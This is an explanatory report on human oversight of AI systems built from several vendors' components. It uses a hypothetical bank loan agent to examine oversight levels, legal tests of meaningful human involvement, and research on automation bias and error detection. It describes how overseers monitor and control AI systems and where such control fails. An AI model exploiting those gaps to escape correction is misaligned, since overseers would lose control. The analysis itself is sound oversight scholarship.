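# Meaningful human oversight of AI systems built from several vendors' components

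## What human oversight is and how a multi-vendor AI system is put together

Human oversight is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce the risks of its use. Lawmakers and companies rely on it where an automated output can prevent someone from getting a loan, a job or a correct diagnosis. An overseer is a person an organisation assigns to monitor the system and intervene.

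Very often the overseer's employer did not build the system. The employer rents a model from one company, runs it on a second company's software and feeds it data from a third. Each separately supplied part is a component, and a company that supplies one or more components is a vendor. Control over such a system depends on what the overseer knows, is able to do and is allowed to do, and any of these can extend to one company's components but not another's.

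### A loan system with parts from five vendors

In a hypothetical example, a bank handles 10,000 loan applications a month. It rents a language model from vendor A. Vendor B's platform turns that model into an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools and other software. Vendor C supplies a credit score, vendor D an identity check, and vendor E the hosting. The bank's engineers connected the parts.

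For each application, the agent takes about 20 actions, which include opening the file, reading the payslips, sending the applicant's details to D, requesting a score from C and writing notes into the bank's records. It ends by recommending approval or refusal. A loan officer then reviews the recommendation and can accept or override it. Overriding means replacing or disregarding one output while the system keeps running.

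That makes 200,000 actions and 10,000 recommendations a month. One percent of the recommendations, or 100 a month, are wrong, and nothing on the officer's screen distinguishes them from the correct ones. An officer who handles forty files a day will meet a wrong one every two or three days on average. Any of the five vendors may be the source of the error. C's score may rely on an outdated entry, D may have reported a false mismatch, A's model may have misread a payslip, B's platform may have skipped a step, or E may have lost a connection. Whatever the source, the error reaches the officer as a single final recommendation.

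### Layers, levels and a loop

The fullest recent attempt to define human oversight came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that someone has to assign the role, train the overseer and give them a place in the organisation. Overseers monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Several people or organisations may share this work. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

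That last clause is demanding, because a bank could assign a reviewer to every file and still fail it if the same hundred wrong recommendations went through each month. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways to meet it, each harder than the one before. In the first, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In the second, they detect errors and decide whether to override the system. In the third, people and the system together do better than either alone, which requires overseers to correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones unchanged.

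*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), focuses more narrowly on real-time oversight, because an operator can then still intervene before an output takes effect. That is a sensible place to start, but in a system with five vendors, much of what might need changing cannot be changed at that moment. The wider definition can cover those changes too.

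Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer includes the task, the AI system, any people who use it and the rules they work under. At the bank, these are lending decisions, the agent with all its components, the loan officer and the lending policy. The oversight layer covers the work of overseeing the task layer, with its own tools, staff and rules. One person can have a role in both layers. The loan officer uses the agent to get through files and also oversees it, and these two roles can conflict if the bank rewards speed.

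The oversight layer usually needs splitting further, into at least three levels:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs as they appear. The loan officer overrides a refusal.
- **Systemic oversight** looks across many cases and changes the system, the task or the staff's training. A risk analyst at the bank notices that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled since spring.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces what regulations and contracts require. A compliance officer demands an explanation from the lending department, or from vendor C.

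Gaube and colleagues tried the scheme on a hiring system that scores recorded job interviews. The hiring manager, who sees individual applicants, can set a score aside and judge the person independently, but stopping the scoring module is up to the technicians and compliance officers, who mostly see benchmarks and reports. Filling in the template also revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

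Overseers at every level follow the same loop. They monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then monitor again to see what the intervention did. Deciding to do nothing counts as a decision. Overseers can also intervene by passing the problem to another level, which is where the boundaries between companies start to matter. In a radiology case from the same paper, a radiologist corrects one report that the AI tool got wrong. The clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports to the vendor, leaving the next step to another company.

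Suppose D's identity check keeps rejecting applicants with two surnames. The loan officer can override each rejection, and the bank's engineers can switch the check off or route those applicants to a person, but neither can repair D's matching rule. The bank has to report the problem to D, and the loop stays open until D acts and the bank learns that it has. Gaube and colleagues list "vendor dependency" among the constraints on the hospital's systemic oversight, along with limited resources and poor IT.

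### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Most descriptions of oversight use only a few terms. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three approaches: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) explains what the Commission's expert group meant by them in 2019. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. A human on the loop monitors its operation and can intervene in its design cycle. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

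At the bank, the loan officer would be in the loop and the board in command. The middle label, "on the loop", fits less well. A head of lending who watches a dashboard is monitoring the system, but A controls the model's design cycle and C controls the score's. The head of lending can redesign only how the bank arranges the parts.

The terms also have a less fixed meaning than their use in policy suggests. Anderson and Fort traced "human in the loop" to a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, part of a line of work on missile fire control. Engineers there treated the human operator as an unpredictable component and wanted the operator's job to be mathematically as simple as possible, ideally no more complex than an amplifier's. Later writers used the phrase for people in training simulations, people who train machine-learning algorithms, and any human involvement at all, so a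 vendor who promises a human in the loop commits to rather little.

Even with the definitions fixed, the labels describe only a person's position relative to the machine and leave open whether that person can change anything. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a sharper test, borrowed from computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute. It represents the software as a fixed program *T* that runs on its own except at certain points, where it takes in an answer from outside. The person is a function *f* that supplies the answers, and the whole system is written *T*<sup>*f*</sup>. A request for an answer is a "real query" if the program can branch at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. The option to halt the program with no output does not count.

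This gives three arrangements:

- In **trivial monitoring** there are no real queries. The person can let the program run or stop it, and the result, if there is one, is the same whoever sits in the chair.
- In **endpoint action** there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- In **involved interaction** there is more than one, often with no limit fixed in advance, and person and program pass the work back and forth.

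The bank could build its review screen in any of these three ways and advertise it as having a human in the loop. If the screen has only "confirm" and "halt" buttons, the officer is a trivial monitor. If the officer makes the final choice between approval and refusal, that is endpoint action. If the officer can also correct the income figure, tell the agent to fetch another payslip and rerun the assessment, as often as needed, the interaction is involved.

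Chiodo and colleagues regard the halt button as a crucial safety role in its own right. They also admit that their classification is hard to apply to a working system, because software may ignore or even invert the answers people give, and ruling this out takes a deep analysis of the program. In the bank's case, part of that program is B's. The bank's engineers can feed in a test file, answer "refuse" and check that a refusal comes out. This shows that the officer's answer can affect the decision on that file, but not that it affects the decisions on the other 9,999.

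The people overseeing a system may also lack the authority to change it, a gap that no analysis of software would reveal. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

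### From model provider to deployer

A chain of companies stands behind the loan officer. The model provider develops the underlying AI model and usually serves it over the internet. The integrator joins the components into one working system. The deployer, a term from the EU AI Act (the European Union's law on artificial intelligence), uses the system under its own authority. The Act uses "provider" differently, to mean whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the loan example, A is the model provider, and the bank is both integrator and deployer. The bank also appears to be the provider under the Act, with the legal duties that brings, because it had the system put together and runs it under its own name.

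Business agents usually seem to combine a model from one firm, a platform from another and tools from several more. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models, and most of the rest relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine of the 30 let customers choose among models from different providers, and 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The index draws on public documents, without testing the agents, and covers general-purpose products, so a bank's tailor-made system would not appear in it.

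Staufer and colleagues call the deployed business agent a "joint product" of the platform and its customer, in which neither fully controls or sees what the other contributes. Their example is HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where companies build agents by filling in templates. The platform automatically selects the model, using only OpenAI's range. Actions need approval by default, but the customer can change this setting, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use customers will make of an agent, and customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

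A product built from several vendors' components can fail because of how they interact, even when each works as its maker intended. Suppose C's service returns a zero when it has no record of a person, and A's model treats the zero as the worst possible score. Newcomers to the country would be refused loans, though each component would pass its own audit. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that harm arises from sequences of steps spread over developers, platforms and deployers, and that no audit of single components can reconstruct it. This seems right for the misread zero but goes too far for some faults. An outdated entry in C's database, for example, is C's problem, and an audit of C might well find it.

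Governments have begun to address the chain as a whole. In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced a governance framework for organisations that deploy agents in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that deployers should clearly divide responsibilities among parties inside and outside the organisation, including model developers, and that agents should seek human approval at defined checkpoints.

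### Who can intervene, and when

People exercise much of their control over an agent before it runs. On the business platforms that Staufer and colleagues examined, customers set the triggers, permitted actions and guardrails by hand. Once deployed, agents on six of the platforms could start in response to an event such as a new email and finish the task without human involvement. In the loan system, the power to intervene passes from one party to another several times between the first design and the last application.

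| Stage | What happens | Who can intervene, and how | The loan officer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A to E build their components; the bank decides which work to give the agent | Each vendor, over its own component; the bank, over the scope of the task | Advice, if the bank asks for it |
| Purchase and integration | The bank chooses vendors, signs contracts and connects the parts | The bank: refuse a component, negotiate access to logs, limit the agent's tools, add approval gates (points where an action waits until a person allows it) | Trying out the review screen |
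| Release | The bank tests the whole system and puts it into service | The bank's management and compliance staff: delay it, or restrict it to small loans | Reporting faults found in the trial |
| Operation | The agent handles 10,000 applications a month | The loan officer: override one recommendation. The bank's engineers: change settings or stop the agent. Any vendor: suspend its own service | Override and escalate |
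| Vendor change | A replaces its model version, or C alters its formula | The vendor decides. The bank can test the new version, postpone it if the vendor permits, switch vendors or stop the agent | Reporting recommendations that look odd |
| Retirement | The bank ends its use, or a vendor withdraws a component | The bank: choose the date and keep the records. A vendor: force the date by withdrawing | Finishing open applications by hand |

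During operation, the platform may not give the bank's engineers all the control listed in their entry. A stop halts the system or one of its components, but Staufer and colleagues found some business platforms where the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

Automated insulin pumps, which adjust a patient's dose using a glucose sensor, show the same division in practice. In the version that Gaube and colleagues describe, patients can override a suggested dose or suspend the automation at any time and dose by hand. Clinicians change the therapy settings, and only the manufacturer updates the pump's software. The patient's power to suspend the automation is useful because the pump has a manual mode. Similarly, a loan officer who suspends the agent needs enough colleagues who can still assess applications without it.

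A vendor's change is the hardest stage for the officer to oversee. If A's new model version raises the share of wrong recommendations from 1% to 2%, the bank gets 200 wrong ones a month instead of 100. An officer with forty files a day then gets one nearly every day instead of every two or three days, and could easily blame a bad week. An analyst who compares override rates over all 10,000 applications is far more likely to notice the change, provided that the officers catch enough of the errors to move the rate and someone has told the analyst which day the model changed.

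## What makes oversight meaningful

The bank's loan officer opens every file and can override any recommendation, so most people would say there is a human in the loop. But the officer reviews forty files in an eight-hour day, which leaves twelve minutes for each. The credit score comes without reasons, and a manager may have mentioned that overrides slow the team down. Researchers and regulators reserve the words "meaningful" and "effective" for oversight that amounts to more than this, and some use them as synonyms. The EDPS calls human involvement meaningful if it is active and improves the system's decisions, rather than being a formality, and effective if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Both definitions depend on better decisions, so oversight that meets one would probably meet the other. Neither definition covers what the officer would need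 to meet it.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive from it four conditions an overseer must meet to reliably prevent a harm. The overseer must have an available action that would prevent the harm (causal power), know of the danger and the action (epistemic access), be able to carry the action out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

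Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone using a tool that assesses university applicants might only need to be able to disregard an assessment and report the problem to the tool's provider. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options" that only seem to give the person influence, such as a broken stop button.

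The officer's power to override could exist in name only because of how vendor B designs or licenses its platform. If the platform emails the refusal as soon as the agent finishes, the applicant may have gone to another lender by the time the officer overrides it the next day, and the override then corrects only the bank's records. B might also include the right to override only in a "supervisor" licence, and the bank might have bought just three for its thirteen officers. Managers can also remove the power without changing the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

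To have epistemic access, an overseer must know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response. The officer doesn't need vendor C's formula, but must know, or be able to find out, that a low score rests on a debt the applicant repaid last year. C can withhold that knowledge by sending only the score. Vendor A can make the officer's knowledge out of date, which is less visible, by changing the model. Suppose an officer learns over several months that the model tends to misread payslips with overtime, and checks those more carefully. If A then replaces the model version and the weakness shifts to payslips in two currencies, the officer will be checking the wrong files.

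Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the overseer's ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can take it away. Their example is a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Vendors can affect the officer's attention only indirectly. E keeps the system running, and B designed the review screen. If E's hosting fails for a morning, tired officers clear the backlog that evening, on a screen that may make them go through the files one by one in an identical format.

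In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops where they asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The workshops give evidence of how such work feels, but four small groups are too few to estimate how often attention fails.

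The last condition, fitting intentions, concerns what the overseer wants. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use that position to mark down applicants whom the system had ranked highly. Less extreme conflicts of motive are probably more common. For example, an officer who must justify each override in writing may let a doubtful refusal stand. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued supposed overpayments of welfare between 2016 and 2019, staff formally reviewed the automated debt notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many staff passed notices without checking them properly.

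The EDPS also describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and credit lending. The participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. At the bank, most pressure to do so would come from inside, but a vendor's pricing could add to it. If B charges for every rerun of an assessment, managers could press officers to request fewer.

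This analysis is conceptual. Sterz and colleagues list many factors that they expect to help or hinder an overseer, but they don't measure the effects. They also leave open how much of each condition is enough, because that varies with the context. For a system with several vendors, a bigger gap is that the conditions describe one person. The loan officer has noticed that D's identity check rejects applicants with two surnames and wants to fix it, but D's engineers, who could fix it, have never heard of the problem. Both companies have competent, well-meaning staff, but neither has an effective overseer of this risk. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each of them meets the conditions, and they suggest that others could adapt the account to groups. A bank with five vendors needs that adaptation, along with some way to bring together the knowledge of a problem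 and the power to fix it.

### From weapons control to tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had faced a similar problem. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British weapons-policy organisation, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The UK government had promised that humans would control its weapons, and Article 36 wanted it to explain what that control would consist of. In a 2016 briefing for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that control should not count as meaningful if a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, with no real awareness of the situation. Diplomats quickly adopted the phrase, perhaps because it left so much undefined.

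The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it more exact content in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. Ordinarily the mechanism is the person's own deliberation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended it to machines and the organisations around them, and set two conditions:

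- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system is in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to review individual cases, so a loan system that refuses applicants automatically could meet both. A system could also fail both even with a loan officer assigned to every file.

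The bank can check tracking without seeing any vendor's code. Its engineers take a finished file, raise the income on the payslip and see whether the recommendation moves towards approval. Then they restore the income, add a second surname and see whether the recommendation stays the same. The loan system would fail the surname check because of D. It would also fail at tracking if C's zero for "no record" led the agent to refuse newcomers to the country, because it would be responding to a gap in a database, which nobody at any of the six companies regards as a reason to refuse a loan.

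D's rejections are a harder case, because D may have designed its check to accept almost any number of false alarms in order to stop impostors. The check then tracks D's reasons, but the bank, which loses honest customers, would weigh the two kinds of error differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to designers and deployers together, which is little help to the bank when the two work for different companies and disagree.

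Tracing requires only one person, but that person has to understand the effects of the whole system. C's analysts know that zero means "no record" but have never seen the bank's agent. A's researchers know how their model treats numbers in general but know nothing about C. The bank's lead engineer, who connected the two, is the obvious candidate if C's documentation explained the zero. If it didn't, the engineer could not have foreseen the refusals, and tracing fails where the components connect, even though each component has its own expert. The bank can reduce this risk before launch by naming a person for the role and getting them the documents, test access and change notices (vendors' warnings that a component will be altered, restricted or withdrawn) they need.

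### What data-protection law counts as involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A company may make such decisions only where they are necessary for a contract, where a law authorises them or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

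All of this applies only if the decision is "solely" automated, which gives companies an incentive to put a person somewhere in the process. The EU's data-protection authorities used to coordinate through the Article 29 Working Party, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since replaced. In guidelines from 2017, revised the following year, the Working Party wrote that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Rijo explains that the Working Party also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds the bank whether or not an applicant complains.

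Authority corresponds roughly to causal power, and competence combined with access to the data corresponds roughly to epistemic access. The guidelines are less helpful with officers who are tired or whose bonuses are at stake. Even the requirements they do set can go unmet at a vendor boundary. An officer who receives C's score without the entries behind it can hardly consider all the relevant data. Since the EU Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

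The EDPS briefing gives practical advice and does not claim to interpret the law. It uses "operator" only for someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to presume that the system is in effect making the decisions and to organise oversight accordingly.

Heavy reliance is difficult to recognise from agreement rates alone. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Careful review can also produce a high rate. If a bank's system is right 99% of the time, a loan officer who catches every wrong recommendation and leaves the others alone will agree with it 99% of the time. A regulator would learn more from the time spent on each file, the information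 the officer opened and the reasons given for the few overrides.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are looser than the EU's. Rijo reports that they permit significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except those involving especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. For an ordinary loan, the test therefore mostly determines whether a British bank must give the applicant those safeguards, while in the EU it determines whether the bank needs one of the three exceptions.

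The Act leaves it mainly to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, to work out what "meaningful" means in practice. Under the ICO's earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, a decision was not solely automated if someone weighed up and interpreted the result before applying it. Its March 2026 draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, covers tools from external vendors as well as in-house ones.

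The UK ICO's draft guidance on automated decision making also lists criteria for meaningful human review. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, a law firm's summary, the reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The ICO also considers that designing or building a system is not in itself meaningful involvement, because it happens before there is a decision to influence.

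That last point separates the legal test from tracing. A careful engineer at C could satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, but the ICO would consider the bank's decisions just as automated however careful the staff of A to E were. The officer has to provide the human involvement, using whatever information the vendors pass on.

The criteria may still change. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation's end date is 29 May 2026, final guidance is due that summer, and a statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

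In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, software deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the authority found no meaningful human involvement in these decisions. Uber has appealed.

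### Blame without control

Putting a person into the process can also harm that person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish, as quoted by the EDPS, writes that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to fly by hand when the automation disengaged.

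In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She had control in the sense that she could have braked, but Uber had given her a monotonous job that made inattention likely. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. US investigators criticised both her distraction and Uber's failure to ensure that its drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors charged only the driver, not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

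According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A moral crumple zone forms when others blame someone who lacked at least one of these. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so.

The illusion of oversight is easier to produce when several vendors are involved. Vendor A's terms of service might require customers to review all outputs. The bank's procedures then assign that review to the loan officer, whose name goes on the refusal letter. When a newspaper finds that the bank has been refusing newcomers, each company can show that checking was someone else's job. Responsibility falls on the loan officer, who had twelve minutes and a three-digit score with which to check the decision.

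People in this position seem to notice it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight of a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are the participants' own feelings, but a manager or a court might still blame them. The EDPS recommends investigating the whole system after a failure. If a controller missed an alert, investigators should find out why there were so many unmanaged alerts. At the bank, they would need evidence from C and A as well as from the officer. None of this excuses an officer who approves files without opening them.

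### Fewer harms or a human decision

The tests so far have somewhat different aims because people disagree about what oversight is for. Sterz et al. and Gaube et al. measure oversight by the harm it prevents, and under Article 14 of the EU AI Act its aim is likewise to reduce risk. Others believe that people have a right to a human decision on important matters, even if a human decides no more accurately than a machine.

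The case for measuring harm is that reviewers can make decisions worse. Suppose the bank's officers catch 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations each month, but also override 50 correct ones. The bank now makes 120 wrong decisions instead of 100. This example is plausible, because experiments have repeatedly found that people miss errors they were there to catch. An applicant wrongly refused by an officer gains nothing from the officer being human, and the bank has spent 2,000 hours of work a month on the reviews. Requiring a reviewer regardless of the outcome may also keep a bad system in use, if it persuades the bank or a regulator that someone is dealing with the errors.

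The bank can count only some of the harm. It learns when an approved borrower defaults, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the loss figures don't include cases where an officer wrongly overrides an approval. A monthly total can also improve while one group does worse. If accuracy is all that matters, there is no argument for human review once the system does better alone. Some people will accept that conclusion, and others will take it as proof that the standard has left something out.

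In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson look for a reason to keep human judges that would hold even as machines improve, since they expect arguments from human accuracy to weaken. They argue that in a democracy, the people who judge others should themselves be subject to judgment. A human judge can imagine being the defendant and could one day become one, which a machine never could. European law contains an old version of this idea. As Rijo recounts, France's data-protection law of 1978 barred courts from basing decisions that involved assessing human behaviour solely on automated processing, long before anyone could compare the error rates of judges and language models.

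This argument is strongest in a courtroom and weaker at a bank, where the officer applies a lending policy and has little in common with a judge. Its main difficulty is that a right to human review could harm the people it should protect. If review raises the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 120 a month, 20 more people get the wrong answer each month, and many of them might have preferred the machine. For similar reasons, Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), found the case for a general right unconvincing and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A right to a human decision also has to specify what the human does, because otherwise an officer could satisfy it by reading out C's score.

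The two sides would disagree in practice if the bank found that its officers prevented no errors. Someone who measures harm would take the officers off routine files and use the 2,000 hours to test the components. Someone who believes in a right to a human decision would keep officers at least for applicants who ask for one, as Article 22 already requires under its contract and consent exceptions. For ordinary loans, review on request seems a reasonable compromise, since most applicants presumably care more about getting the right answer than about who gives it. But the officer who hears the appeal must be able to find out more than the first screen showed. For example, if an applicant insists that C's entry is out of date, someone at the bank must be able to make C check it.

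## How well people detect AI errors and what helps them

Reviewing loan recommendations, like reading X-rays or screening luggage, means looking through many acceptable cases for a few bad ones. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, describes how well people do such detection tasks. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that the overseer flags. The base rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong.

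### Sixty catches and 495 false alarms

The bank's base rate is 1%, so 100 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong. If its loan officers have a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, they catch 60 of the wrong recommendations and miss 40. They also flag 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so 60 of their 555 flags are right, or about 11%.

Even a fairly low false-alarm rate produces many errors here, because there are 99 correct recommendations for every wrong one. If the officers overrode the recommendation on every file they flagged, they would miss 40 errors and override 495 correct recommendations, so the bank would make 535 wrong decisions a month instead of 100. With a hit rate of 60%, they would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.6% for overriding to correct more errors than it caused. A flag should therefore lead to a second check, such as a phone call or a fresh document, before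 anyone changes the decision.

When the AI system is more accurate, a smaller share of the officers' flags are correct. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, 39% of the same officers' flags would be correct. At 1%, an officer who reviews forty files a day raises about two flags a day and is right about once every four working days, and few people would keep flagging files for long with that record.

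An officer who starts flagging less may still be just as good at recognising errors. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity (the ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones) from the criterion (how suspicious someone must be before raising a flag). The table below holds sensitivity constant and changes only the criterion. It uses the theory's standard assumption that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct recommendations and one for wrong ones.

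| How readily officers flag a file | Wrong recommendations caught, of 100 | Correct ones flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 30 | about 76 | 28% |
| As in the example | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| Readily | 80 | about 1,440 | 5% |

The best row for the bank depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless check. A memo telling officers to be more careful may only move them down a row. They need better information, more time or more skill to catch more errors without raising more false alarms.

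The 60% is also an average over different kinds of error. Perhaps half the wrong recommendations come from misread payslips, and officers catch 90% of those because the payslip is in the file. The other half come from outdated entries behind vendor C's score, and officers catch only 30% of those because few of the files contain any sign of the error. Concentrating harder would hardly help officers catch more of the second kind. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work.

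### Automation bias, vigilance and fading skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output with less scrutiny than it needs. It leads people to follow wrong recommendations despite contrary evidence (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the system gave no warning (errors of omission). Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also found that complacency, a related problem in which people check a usually reliable system too little, arose when other tasks competed for people's attention, as they do for a loan officer who answers customers' calls between files.

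The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about industrial process control in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She found it ironic that a company automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly.

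Bainbridge was just as worried about operators losing their skills. People lose skills they don't use, yet operators have to take over in the unusual situations that demand the most skill. At the bank, an officer who last assessed an application from scratch two years ago will find it harder to notice that the agent has misjudged a seasonal worker's income. Someone hired after the agent arrived may never have learned to assess one from scratch. The hit rate could fall from 60% to 40% over several years even if the bank and its vendors changed nothing.

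Laboratory studies may exaggerate some of these effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine studies used workers from Amazon's crowdwork platform, who had no stake or expertise in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Crowdworkers also earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no evidence of the bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. When experts on realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. This should make a bank somewhat more hopeful that its loan officers will catch AI errors, but thirteen studies of such different tasks are too few to show how much more.

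### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of the earlier experiments. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their typical spread, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

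People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Both results can be true because the AI helped people, but not enough to match its own accuracy.

The benefit of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews alone, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. They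 suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

Almost all of these experiments predate the language models that companies use today. Their results also varied widely, and according to a later paper, the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. The dependence on the relative ability of the human and the AI is more likely to last. If it does, human review will reduce accuracy on more and more tasks as the models improve, unless the reviewer contributes something the model lacks.

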